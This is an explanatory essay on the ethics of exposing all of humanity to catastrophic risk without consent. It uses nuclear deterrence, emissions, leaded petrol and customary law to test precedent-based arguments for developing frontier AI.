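# Nuclear deterrence and fossil fuel emissions as precedents for putting humanity at risk without its consent

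## What does it mean to put all of humanity at risk without its consent?

A few human activities expose everyone alive to some chance of catastrophe. Nuclear-armed states deter attack by threatening retaliation, and an all-out war with their arsenals could kill people in countries that weren't involved. Burning fossil fuels warms the climate for everyone, including people who have hardly burned any. A few companies are building frontier AI, the most capable current systems, which some of the builders think could end in disaster. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as putting the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe between 10% and 25%, including misuse by people and states.

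Hardly anyone asked the people who would bear the harm whether they consented. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI's risks and gave most of the responsibility for dealing with those risks to developers and governments. Some people argue from precedent that humanity has lived with nuclear weapons and emissions for decades, so it evidently accepts such risks, and a new one needs no special permission. Opponents reply that the old cases are also wrong, even though they are common. Judging between these views requires some ideas from moral philosophy and a few from accident law.

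A risk imposition is an act or policy that exposes other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm happens. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, counts any realistic possibility of harm as a risk, even if nobody can put a number on it. This broad definition is useful here because nobody has a reliable probability for nuclear war or runaway AI. The morality of imposing a risk also depends on more than its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) contrasts a man who throws a brick down at someone with a man who throws it off a high building without looking. Both endanger people, and the moral difference between them is not obviously a difference in probability. The harm at issue throughout this report is a global catastrophe, an event that kills a large share of humanity or all of it, or ends civilisation.

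Consent can be actual, tacit or hypothetical. Actual consent is agreement that a person gives knowing what is at stake and free to refuse. The model is informed consent in medicine, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes as letting a single patient with no expertise veto some interventions, even against the will of many others. Tacit consent is what an observer infers from conduct, such as staying in a place, using something or not objecting. Whether people have given even tacit consent to nuclear weapons or emissions is a question of evidence. Hypothetical consent is the agreement that people would supposedly give if asked under fair conditions.

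Hypothetical consent depends on the conditions under which we imagine people choosing. John Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of a society without knowing which place in it they would occupy, and thought they would make the worst place as good as possible. John Harsanyi imagined the same kind of choice but let people know what share of the population was in each position, and concluded that they would choose the highest average benefit. Hypothetical consent is an argument about what it would be reasonable to accept, and it doesn't require anyone to have actually agreed.

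### Why consent is hard to demand

A rule that nobody may expose anyone else to risk without permission would be unworkable. You have a right that I do not kill you. If you also had a right that I do nothing to raise your chance of dying, however slightly, I could not drive through your town without your permission, and probably could not do much else. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem. Discussions of it usually start with Robert Nozick, who asked in 1974 how small a chance of violating someone's rights would itself violate them.

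Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, considers two solutions to the problem. One is a probability threshold below which a risk violates no right, but it is unclear where to set it. Nozick had already noted that a minimum probability looks arbitrary in a tradition that sets no minimum size of harm, where even stealing a pin violates the owner's rights. The other solution allows people to infringe the right as long as they pay compensation, but then an ordinary motorist would have to compensate everyone along the road. Holm finds serious practical problems with both and thinks the problem seems fatal to the right unless someone can say where the threshold lies.

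Steigleder is more hopeful, arguing that each of us has a right not to face risks of serious harm from others without sufficient reason, but also a limited right to do things that slightly endanger others. A risk needs special justification only if generally permitting it would damage the well-being of those exposed, and not if generally banning it would cripple everyone's freedom to act. This view leaves open what counts as a "sufficient reason", but it shows that the paralysis argument defeats only an absolute right against risk and does not make large risks any easier to justify.

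*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) illustrates the difference between negligible and serious risks with a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would have nothing to object to if the chance were 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>, but at 1% the driver plainly needs their permission, and the harmlessness of crossing a street doesn't change that.

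Requiring consent only for large risks still leaves a second obstacle, the veto problem. If every affected person has the right to refuse, one refusal stops the project. Häggström takes this point from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argues that a universal veto would amount to a ban on projects that affect many people, while any weaker arrangement leaves some of them "without the right to opt out", which Hansson declines to call informed consent. Häggström accepts that the medical standard does not fit, but still wants collective consent to advanced AI, through elections in which its risks are central to the campaign and voters understand them. This would be much better than nothing, but it would still expose the people who lost the vote to those risks, and an election in one country would not obtain consent from people in other countries.

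### Substitutes for consent

If consent can't be obtained, the risk has to be justified in some other way to the people who bear it. There are three main possible justifications, and the example of an imaginary town helps show how they differ.

A hypothetical town has 10,000 residents, all of whom drive. Each year, each resident has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being killed by someone else's car, so about one resident a year dies this way. Each also gets $5,000 a year in benefits from the roads. On the hill above the town is a quarry whose owner lives elsewhere and sells the stone elsewhere. Its blasting throws rock into the streets and gives each resident another 1-in-10,000 chance of death, which adds one expected death a year. The owner makes $15 million from the quarry. In this example, each death counts as a loss of $10 million.

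The simplest test is whether total benefits exceed total costs. Driving brings in $50 million and costs $10 million, and the quarry brings in $15 million and costs $10 million, so both pass. In accident law, *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (Fletcher 1972) calls this the paradigm of reasonableness: if a risk does more good than harm overall, the victim has to absorb the loss. The rule gives an answer in every case without forbidding all risky activity, but it takes no account of who gains and who dies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, judged on expected deaths alone, one must choose to expose a single person to a 90% chance of death over exposing a hundred people to a 1% chance each, because 0.9 is less than 1. Many people would want to spread the danger instead.

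Fletcher himself preferred a standard of reciprocity. People must put up with the risks they all impose on one another, but may claim compensation for a risk greater in degree and different in kind from any they impose in return. Two airplanes in the same sky endanger each other about equally, but a pilot also endangers the household below, which poses no risk to the pilot. By this standard, driving in the town is fair and the quarry is not. Many of Fletcher's one-way risks are still lawful and even sensible, and the person who creates them simply has to pay for the damage. In one of his cases, a captain kept a ship tied to someone else's dock through a two-day storm. The court agreed that this was reasonable but still made the defendant pay $500 for the damage to the dock.

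Hansson uses reciprocity to test whether a risk is acceptable in the first place. Exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it belongs to an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. This version counts benefits as well as dangers, which helps against a critic like Slavny (2024), who argues in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate* that two considerations override reciprocity: who could have avoided the risk and who gets the benefits. Suppose the quarry owner paid every resident $1,200 a year. The rocks would still fly in only one direction, but by the town's own reckoning each resident would gain overall, since a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $10 million loss works out to $1,000. The payment doesn't change the risk as Fletcher measures it, but Hansson's test can take it into account.

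The remaining candidate, justifiability to each person, comes from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism. On this view, an act is wrong if it would break any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject. Individuals' objections are compared one at a time, not added together. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) illustrates the rule with Bob, whose death would spare ten million people a slight discomfort. Bob's objection to being killed is stronger than any one person's objection to the discomfort, so killing him is wrong.

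Whether people can reasonably reject a risk depends on when they object. Beforehand (*ex ante*), each resident of the town sees a danger worth $1,000 and a benefit worth $5,000, and has no good reason to reject driving. Afterwards (*ex post*), one resident is dead, and no inconvenience to a motorist outweighs that death. The ex post view therefore forbids the quarry but, unfortunately, also forbids driving. For this reason, Johann Frick and others defend the ex ante view for risks that society runs as a whole. Rüger rejects Frick's version, partly because it gives the lives of identified people priority in principle over those of victims nobody can yet identify. He would rather repair the ex post view.

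The ex ante view does not settle the quarry case neatly. The residents are third parties, who neither create the risk nor gain from it, and each can complain of bearing a 1-in-10,000 chance of death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism treats such a complaint as reasonable on its face, using the example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who wants no part of aviation but lives under a flight path. But the theory requires comparing complaints one by one, and the owner stands to lose a whole business, while each resident faces only a small risk of death. Endörfer likewise reads the ex ante view as permitting air travel over people like Jeb. He objects that it would then entitle an injured person only to compensation discounted by the unlikelihood of the injury, which in the town would mean $1,000 for a loss of $10 million.

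Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, doubts that contractualism can avoid aggregation at all, because its principles either add up harms under another name or, when applied to ordinary risky conduct, "would rule out all action". That may be too harsh, but contractualism still explains why Jeb has a complaint better than it settles what to do about it.

### When the harm would fall on everyone

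Now suppose the owner closes the quarry and builds a reservoir on the hill that has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of bursting and drowning the whole town. Each resident's risk and the expected number of deaths, one a year, are the same as before, but now nobody dies unless the reservoir bursts, in which case everyone does.

If total benefit is measured in expected deaths, it cannot reflect that difference. It even counts a familiar kind of caution as a mistake, since someone who prefers a 1-in-1,000 chance of one death to a 1-in-100,000 chance of fifty has chosen the option with more expected deaths. Häggström applies the same calculation to a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people and gets 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström gives this number great weight but doesn't treat it as decisive, because decision theorists have never settled how to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous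 harms.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström discusses, has said that a 2% chance of extinction from AI development would be worth taking, given the other dangers AI might save us from. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If each release carried a 2% risk, humanity would have less than an even chance of surviving 35 releases.

The ex post view is strict about traffic but more permissive about the reservoir. Endörfer calls a harm foreseeable when it is nearly certain that at least one person will suffer it, and allows that even an ex post contractualist might discount harms below that threshold by their improbability. Driving in the town meets the threshold over a few years. The reservoir does not, because the chance that anyone drowns this year is 1 in 10,000. A theory that would ban cars but permit the reservoir is probably based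 too heavily on cases of scattered accidents.

Reciprocity requires people to exchange risks, not just share them. Whoever causes a global catastrophe is likely to die in it too, just as the taxi driver would have gone into the canal with the passengers. But a farmer who does nothing to endanger an AI company or a nuclear-armed state is not treated any more fairly because its leaders are also in danger.

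Fletcher thought compensation made one-way risks tolerable, but after extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive it. After a lesser catastrophe, the courts and insurers may be gone. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes that it is wrong to risk harm beyond what anyone could realistically repair. A global catastrophe would far exceed that limit. But a single death is also beyond repair, so the constraint needs its own answer to the paralysis problem.

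People also cannot move away from a risk to all of humanity. Scanlon describes a city that must dig up hazardous waste, some of which will escape into the air. Officials put up fences and warn people to stay indoors, and a resident who climbs the fence to have a look cannot complain about being harmed. That seems right because the resident had a real chance to stay safe. The people below the reservoir could at least move to another valley, so someone might read their staying as tacit consent. Nobody can move out of reach of a changed climate or a hostile superintelligence, so staying put is very weak evidence of consent to those risks.

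Nobody can ask people not yet born for their consent. Contractualists can handle some of their claims. If a power plant will leak radiation in two centuries, the people it sickens will have an objection, and we can consider it now. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if humanity dies out, no future people will exist to object, so it is hard for contractualists to identify anyone wronged by the loss of the future. Derek Parfit proposed letting existing people object on impartial grounds, though this brings contractualism close to adding up different people's interests, which it was meant to avoid.

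People who simply add up expected lives have the opposite problem. If they include Nick Bostrom's estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> possible future people on Earth, a one-in-a-million risk means a loss of ten billion expected lives instead of 8,000, and almost any precaution seems worth taking. Häggström has come to regard this calculation as a detour. If the danger is near enough, it threatens the eight billion people alive today, and they could be asked for their consent.

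## Can a widespread practice show that a risk is permissible?

People who argue from precedent rarely spell the argument out. In full, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nuclear-armed states and large emitters of greenhouse gases expose everyone to a chance of global catastrophe without their consent.
2. What they do is permissible.
3. Developing advanced AI is like what they do in every way that matters morally.
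4. So developing advanced AI is permissible.

Anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the conclusion. Few people would dispute the first premise, which is descriptive. The second is a moral judgment that is easy to miss because "we already live with these risks" sounds like a statement of fact.

A looser version of this argument is common in debates about technology. Samuel (2024), in *Objection 1*, a newsletter piece on AI and consent, discusses the claim that inventors have never needed the public's permission, since a few individuals decided by fiat to introduce the printing press, the telegraph and electricity. Samuel replies that the fact that society let them do so doesn't make it appropriate, that consulting the public was hard before mass communications, and that none of those inventions threatened to wipe out humanity. For the few technologies that do, governments have at least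 attempted oversight, through the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. This complicates any appeal to precedent, because the nuclear record includes both the arsenals and the treaties meant to restrain them, and it isn't obvious why only the arsenals should count.

### Running the argument backwards

The third premise is only that the old and new cases deserve the same verdict. Someone who thinks nuclear deterrence is wrong can accept that premise and conclude that building advanced AI is wrong too. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues for an international duty to regulate AI, also uses the comparison to urge caution. It argues that many AI experts now rank the danger of AI alongside that of nuclear war, and that we take nuclear war seriously even though we don't think it very likely, so we should be cautious about AI too. Häggström likewise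 sees a warning about how AI companies release their models in the first atomic bomb test, which went ahead despite some remaining doubt about whether it could ignite the atmosphere.

The inference can also run from AI to deterrence. Someone who is more confident that no company may gamble with everyone's life than that deterrence is acceptable could conclude that both are wrong. Similarity alone cannot settle which way to reason, because that depends on which verdict we have better grounds for.

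The second and third premises also depend on each other. Suppose deterrence is permissible because a state that disarmed alone would be vulnerable to an armed rival. AI development is then relevantly similar only if stopping would leave the developer, or its country, just as vulnerable. If emissions are permissible because people need heat and food, AI has to meet a need of that kind for the comparison to hold. A new technology might meet one of these conditions, both or neither.

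Some people leave excuses aside and compare only the size of the risks. Hansson (2004), in *Fallacies of risk*, describes the sheer size fallacy as the inference that people should accept a risk because it is smaller than one they already accept. An example is telling people to accept a chemical because lightning is more dangerous, even though nobody can choose between the two. A comparison can guide a decision directly only when the things compared are alternatives, such as two pesticides for a farmer who needs one of them.

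Nuclear war and AI are not alternatives in this sense, and their risks add up. Suppose, for illustration, that nuclear war has a 1-in-1,000 chance of ending civilisation each year and that AI adds another 1 in 1,000. Civilisation's chance of surviving a century then falls from about 90% to about 82%. Scott Aaronson avoids this mistake in his case for accepting some risk from AI, because he hopes that AI would reduce the other dangers. If it would, the risks do belong in a single decision, but his argument then depends on that hope and not on precedent.

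*Fallacies of risk* (Curry, 2013), a blog post that reprints much of Hansson's list, adds that each fallacy has a converse. Even if one risk is wrong to impose, a larger one may not be, because it may bring much greater benefits or be much harder to avoid.

### Tolerated, endorsed, lawful or right

Hansson also points out that people seldom accept a risk by itself; they accept a package of the risk, its benefits and perhaps other things. So before we apply anyone's acceptance to a new case, we need to know what they accepted and in what sense.

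Suppose the quarry above the imaginary town has thrown rocks into the streets for thirty years and nobody has complained. This shows that the residents tolerate the blasting, but they may do so because they think complaining is useless or can't afford a lawyer. To endorse it, they would have to want it to continue even if they could easily stop it. The blasting may be lawful, but perhaps only because the council never considered it. Even if the council had voted for it and most residents were pleased, it might still wrong the family whose house is nearest the rock face.

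The Non-Proliferation Treaty is an example of tolerance without endorsement. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, expecting the nuclear-armed states to negotiate disarmament in good faith. Progress has been slow, and most non-nuclear states have tolerated this. Doyle (2010), in *Reviving Nuclear Ethics*, argues that they can justify their tolerance for as long as the United States remains committed to disarming eventually, but cannot justify making it permanent. Their decades of patience should not be counted as acceptance, because that patience is conditional on the expectation of disarmament.

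### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume complained in the eighteenth century that moralists moved from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. Someone who infers that a risk is permissible because governments everywhere impose it takes the same step. Doyle describes a lasting disagreement over this in nuclear ethics. Deontologists, who judge acts by principles and duties, hold that facts alone cannot establish what we ought to do. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, give facts a larger role. But even a consequentialist needs a moral premise, such as that fewer deaths are better, and the number of governments that impose a risk is then relevant only as evidence about its results.

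A widespread practice can sometimes show that a risk is permissible, and this is the best defence of the second premise. The nine countries with nuclear weapons include democracies and dictatorships, and they have kept their arsenals through many changes of leader. When rulers who agree on little else all decline to give something up, they may face a real constraint, and outsiders should hesitate to conclude from theory that they could simply stop. The case is even stronger for fossil fuels, since for most of the industrial age no country could have fed and heated its people without them.

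How much we can learn from a practice depends on who decides to follow it and whether they would notice a mistake. Farmers who plant late every year probably know something about frost, because they lose the crop if they are wrong. A quarry owner's thirty years of blasting are mostly evidence that blasting is profitable. Leaders of nuclear-armed states fall between these two cases. They would suffer in a nuclear war, but so would billions of people whose interests they have much less reason to consider. Most states also manage without nuclear weapons of their own, which suggests that not every state needs them.

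Survival is also poor evidence of safety when the feared event would happen only once. Even a reckless arrangement would probably have lasted several decades if its annual chance of ending civilisation was small. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* attributes humanity's survival partly to luck, including the fact that nuclear weapons are hard to make. If people could have built them in a basement from hardware-store materials, organised human life would probably not have survived the twentieth century. Nielsen (2026) notes in *Which Future?* that on at least two occasions a single person chose to stop a full-scale nuclear exchange. This record is much better evidence that states find deterrence hard to abandon than that deterrence is safe.

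Frontier AI is only a few years old, so it has no comparable record. Any evidence of necessity from a practice's long history therefore applies to AI only through the similarity premise, and a company would have to show that it, too, cannot stop.

The other defence is that a morality which condemns every government is too demanding. Doyle reports that during the Cold War realists called nuclear abolitionists dangerously idealistic, while the abolitionists, arguing from Kant, called deterrence morally incoherent. The realists had a point, since a rule that would require a government to leave its own citizens defenceless may be mistaken. But nearly every government permitted slavery for much of recorded history, and a morality that condemned them all for it would have been correct.

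One can condemn a practice without demanding that everyone stop it immediately. Joseph Nye's *Nuclear Ethics* (1986), as Doyle summarises it, rejected absolute pacifism but attached maxims to deterrence, including reducing the risk of nuclear war in the near term and relying less on nuclear weapons over time. If AI developers want to use deterrence as a precedent, they should have to accept similar conditions, and it is hard to see how a race to build ever more powerful systems would meet the second one.

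### How law treats custom

Common practice has more authority in law than in moral philosophy. There is no world legislature, and much of international law is unwritten. The Statute of the International Court of Justice lists "international custom, as evidence of a general practice accepted as law" among the sources of law the Court applies. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, finds two requirements in that phrase in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries*. The first is what states do (state practice), and the second is their belief that the law requires or permits it (*opinio juris*).

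The UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2019) sets out the International Law Commission's two requirements for a customary rule. The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, although it need not be old. States must also follow it "with a sense of legal right or obligation", rather than from mere usage or habit. Governments commonly put out flags for visiting leaders, for example, without believing that the law requires it. Lawyers must establish each requirement separately, so they cannot infer the belief from the practice alone. This is why the International Court of Justice, in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, had to consider what states believed as well as what they had done.

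States' silence about a practice can count as acceptance, but only if they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. A government that didn't know about the practice, or had no real chance to object, has not accepted it by staying silent.

If enough states object to a practice, it is not generally accepted and no customary rule forms. Even if a rule forms, a state is exempt provided that it objected clearly while the rule was forming, told other states of its objection and maintains it. Lawyers call such a state a persistent objector. The exemption applies only to the objector and does not protect it from physical danger. A state exempt from a rule allowing nuclear deterrence could still be harmed by fallout from a nuclear war.

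These rules are an awkward model for AI companies for two reasons. First, only the conduct of states, and in some cases of international organisations, can create custom. If every AI company took the same risk, that would not begin to establish a right under customary law, although governments' responses might. Second, the belief that matters is that of governments, so even a perfectly established custom would not show that the people living in those states had accepted the practice. An activity can also be challenged in court even when nearly every state engages in it, as recent climate rulings on greenhouse gas emissions illustrate.

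### The tugs without radios

Companies more often encounter custom in negligence law, where the question is whether someone took reasonable care. The usual defence is that the defendant did what everyone in the business does. An American appeal court considered this defence in 1932, after two tugs lost two barges in a gale.

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* were each towing three coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, towards New York. At about midnight on 8 March, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. By noon the next day the wind had risen to a gale. The last barge in each tow began to leak, its pumps failed, and it sank on the 10th, after rescuers had taken off the crew.

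At 10 p.m. on the 8th, two hours before the tugs passed the breakwater, the weather bureau at Arlington had broadcast a forecast of stronger winds. Neither tug received it. Each had a radio on board, but the sets belonged to the masters and didn't work. The cargo owners argued that a tug without a working receiver was unseaworthy. According to the trial court's opinion, *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp.*, the tugs' owner replied that the weather had not looked bad until the tows were far beyond shelter. Custom was also an issue on appeal, since most coastal lines did not supply their tugs with radios.

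In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand (1932) held the tugs liable, along with the leaky barges. He accepted that reasonable prudence is usually the same as common prudence, but denied that common prudence ever sets the standard, because a whole industry may have been slow to adopt a useful device. Radios were cheap and reasonably reliable, and they gave tugs warnings they could get no other way. Hand wrote that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

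That sentence goes further than the case required. Hand also found that there was "no custom at all" about radios, because one line supplied them and the others left the matter to their crews. The court therefore had only to decide that the more careful operators were right, not to overrule a settled practice.

Hand did rely on what others in the business had done, though. Four other tows had gone into the breakwater that day, and two of their masters testified that they had heard the morning forecast or something like it. Hand called them impartial experts whose own conduct confirmed their opinion. So he treated practice as good evidence when it came from informed people making the decision at issue, but as a poor excuse when it came from people who hadn't bothered to find out. An AI company could therefore fairly cite what its most careful competitors do, but showing that a practice is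 common among competitors would not be enough.

The analogy with global risk is limited because a radio cost very little, whereas a country that gave up its nuclear weapons might lose a great deal. Hand's reasoning counts most strongly against companies that omit cheap precautions, and less strongly against a state that honestly cannot find any.

### Leaded petrol and the ozone layer

For much of the twentieth century, cars around the world burned petrol containing lead, and people who had never owned a car breathed the exhaust. Refrigerators and spray cans used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which damage the ozone layer that shields life from ultraviolet light. Nielsen observes that the inventors of both meant to help humanity, and that critics had little success because the benefits seemed so large and the harms so easy to dispute. Governments eventually changed their minds. In 1987 they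 agreed to phase out CFCs under the Montreal Protocol, which every UN member has since joined. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

In 1960, someone could have argued from precedent for a new fuel additive that was no more poisonous than lead. Nearly every country allowed leaded petrol, few people were protesting, and the new additive was similar. This argument would have had the same support as its modern counterpart, but its second premise, that the existing practice was permissible, would have been false.

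Defenders of deterrence and fossil fuels can reply that the world gave up lead and CFCs once it understood the damage and had substitutes, whereas nuclear weapons and emissions have survived decades of scrutiny. This is a fair reply, because a practice that persists after people understand its harms has more in its favour than one that persists through ignorance. Looking only at abandoned practices also gives a biased sample, since many things that once alarmed people turned out to be fine. But substitutes take time to arrive, and a practice that was unavoidable in one decade may be an unjustified habit in the next. Fossil fuel use may be partway through that change.

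The world also had time to learn from the damage done by lead and CFCs. People could measure lead in children's blood and then ban it. Nielsen counts CFCs, and even climate change, as serious harms that don't threaten civilisation, and considers nuclear weapons more dangerous. After a nuclear war or the loss of control over a superintelligent AI, we may not get the chance to correct the practice that caused it.

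### The demand for consistency

The precedents still support a more modest argument. Anyone who condemns AI development because it endangers everyone without their consent should either condemn nuclear arsenals and fossil fuel emissions for the same reason or explain how they differ. Ignoring them suggests that the critic's real objection to AI is something other than the lack of consent.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, meets the demand by widening the principle beyond private companies. Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic, sees a double-digit percentage chance that the technology such companies are building will destroy humanity's future, and writes that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. Carlsmith adds in a footnote that ideally no single government or multilateral project would be in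 that position either, but is less sure that this is feasible.

Taking a job at one of those companies might itself seem inconsistent. Carlsmith answers that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence do not currently justify the risk, and that the only viable justification for trying to build it is that someone else may do so anyway. Defenders of deterrence make much the same argument against disarming alone. In both cases the justification weakens if the parties could stop together, so Carlsmith supports coordinated, enforced restraint on AI. A company that relies on this justification while resisting workable agreements on such restraint would be like a state that says it cannot disarm alone and then refuses to negotiate.

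Critics who protest against AI but have never thought about nuclear missiles may well be inconsistent. This inconsistency is a fault in the critics, and they can correct it by protesting against the missiles too.

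## Can nuclear deterrence be justified to the people it endangers?

The argument from precedent works only if nuclear deterrence is permissible. Defenders of deterrence credit it with preventing a third world war, but it endangers the citizens of the states that practise it and of their rivals, as well as billions of others who might go hungry after a war between them. A justification that satisfies Americans or Russians may give Zambians little reason to accept the risk.

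### How large the danger is

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), they had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Some 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, available for use, and 4,012 were deployed with missiles or aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert. Russia and the United States have about 83% of the usable warheads.

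The world total of nuclear warheads has fallen since the Cold War because the United States and Russia dismantled old ones faster than they deployed new ones. SIPRI expects that trend to reverse. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the usable stockpile was about 130 warheads larger than a year earlier. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

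Most victims of a large nuclear war would probably starve. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would spread around the world and dim the sun for years. In 2022 climate and food scientists modelled several such wars. The table shows four of their cases, which assume that international food trade stops and that people eat half the grain now fed to livestock. The last column shows how many people would have no food by the end of the second year if everyone else got just enough to live on.

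| War | Warheads used on cities | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| India–Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and allies–Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

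In the largest war, about fifteen people would starve for each one the bombs killed, and many of those who starved would be in countries that nobody attacked. Crops would yield about 90% fewer calories in the worst years. Even the smallest war would cut harvests by 7% for several years, a bigger drop than any since records began in 1961.

These are scenarios, not forecasts. A 2025 review by the US National Academies found large uncertainties in the chain of events behind them, including how much of a city would burn and how high the smoke would rise. The UN General Assembly has set up a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, which is due to report in 2027. The death tolls also depend on what the survivors do. If they ate all the animal feed, wasted nothing and shared food equally across the world, there would be enough for everyone even after the third war in the table, but governments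 with hungry citizens are unlikely to share that generously.

Nobody has a reliable figure for the yearly chance of nuclear war. Nye (2023), in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, recalls some of the guesses. In 1960 the writer C. P. Snow thought nuclear war within a decade was "a mathematical certainty". President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and one in two, though he didn't necessarily mean an unlimited nuclear war. In 1985 the physicist Richard Garwin worked through an example that began with a 1% chance a year. Such estimates differ partly because they refer to different kinds of war, from the use of a single battlefield weapon to an exchange of thousands. They also differ because two sides have never used nuclear weapons against each other, so any estimate depends on judgments about how close the near misses came to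 war and how much leaders learned from them.

Even a small yearly chance of nuclear war adds up over decades. If the chance is 1% a year, the chance of at least one war in 80 years is about 55% (1 − 0.99<sup>80</sup>). At 0.1% a year, it is about 8%.

Nye objects that this treats each year as a separate coin toss, when nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because the crisis of 1962 had frightened everyone. That is a good reason not to assume a constant 1%, but the risk still accumulates. The chance of surviving 80 years is the product of the chances of surviving each year, given survival up to then. Uncertainty about the yearly risk also changes the total. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be a constant 0.1% or a constant 1.9%, the average is 1%, but the chance of war over 80 years is about 43%, not 55%.

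The total chance of nuclear war stays low only if the yearly chance keeps falling. In Garwin's example, the yearly chance starts at 1% and falls by a fifth each year, which makes the chance for all time about 5%. Nye thinks "we can live moral lives with that probability". But if the world had followed this schedule since 1985, the yearly chance would now be about one in a million. That is hard to believe when arms control is breaking down and SIPRI's director says the dangers are growing.

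### Counting expected deaths

A high risk might still be worth running if the alternative were worse. The philosopher Douglas Lackey compared the risks of deterrence and unilateral disarmament in 1982 and restated the result in *Immoral Risks* (1985). Under deterrence, the most likely nuclear war is one in which both sides fire. If the United States alone gave up its nuclear weapons, the most likely nuclear war would be a one-sided attack on it. Lackey estimated that the two-sided war would kill at least fifteen times as many people, so deterrence saves lives only if it makes war more than fifteen times less likely. For example, if a disarmed United States faced a 15% chance of nuclear attack over some period, deterrence would have to bring the chance of a two-sided war below 1%. Lackey did not believe that deterrence was that effective.

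The factor of fifteen is uncertain because it depends heavily on what an attacker would do to a country that couldn't fire back. Going by the famine figures in the table, a full-scale war would starve about 21 times as many people as an attack with a hundred small warheads, but fewer than six times as many as an attack with 250. This comparison is crude, since the smaller attacks are on Indian and Pakistani cities. An attacker might also need only a few warheads, or only the threat of them. Lackey's calculation includes only lives, so it leaves out the chance of nuclear blackmail, which Lackey discussed in other work.

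No one knows how much more likely an attack on a disarmed country would be. Nye fears that unilateral disarmament could embolden aggressors, so that a country that accepted defeat to avoid death would suffer both. Lackey's calculation therefore doesn't refute deterrence, but it sets a demanding test. If a two-sided war would be many times deadlier than a one-sided one, a defender of deterrence has to believe that it makes war many times less likely.

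### Threatening what it would be wrong to do

Many people would object to nuclear deterrence even if it were certain to work, because it involves threatening to kill huge numbers of innocent people. It seems wrong for a state to make such a threat and mean it, even if the state never has to carry it out.

In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Kavka imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by intending to retaliate, because its rival would detect a bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would be wrong because it would kill millions of innocent people in the attacking country and elsewhere, and might even destroy the human race. But forming the intention to retaliate will very likely prevent the attack.

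Kavka argues that when the stakes are this high, the nation should do whatever has by far the best expected results, provided there is at most a small risk that it will do something inherently evil. It should therefore form the intention to retaliate. This contradicts the almost unquestioned principle that it is wrong to intend what you know it would be wrong to do. We blame a would-be murderer, for example, even if the victim dies of a heart attack first. Kavka thinks the principle usually holds because an intention usually matters only through the act it leads to. A deterrent intention is unusual because the intention itself affects the opponent, and if it succeeds, the nation never retaliates.

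A second paradox is that, in some situations, only someone who is not fully rational or not fully good can do the right thing. A leader who is both rational and good cannot sincerely intend to retaliate if they see conclusive reasons not to.

Kavka admits that few real situations are likely to fit the description exactly, since bluffing will often work. His argument also supports actual arsenals less than it first seems to. It permits intending to retaliate only if the expected results, including those for people who might starve abroad, are much better with that intention than without it, and only if the chance of actually retaliating is small.

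McMahan (1985), in *Deterrence and Deontology*, also rejects the objection from wrongful intentions, though he opposes deterrence himself. He thinks the objection misses the real problem. If the ban on such intentions isn't absolute, a defender can say that peace and freedom outweigh it. If it is absolute, then running a deterrent that never fails is as wrong as fighting a nuclear war, which is absurd. McMahan points out that the American Catholic bishops held that it was wrong to intend to kill the innocent, yet conditionally accepted deterrence, though they would never have accepted the burning of cities on any conditions.

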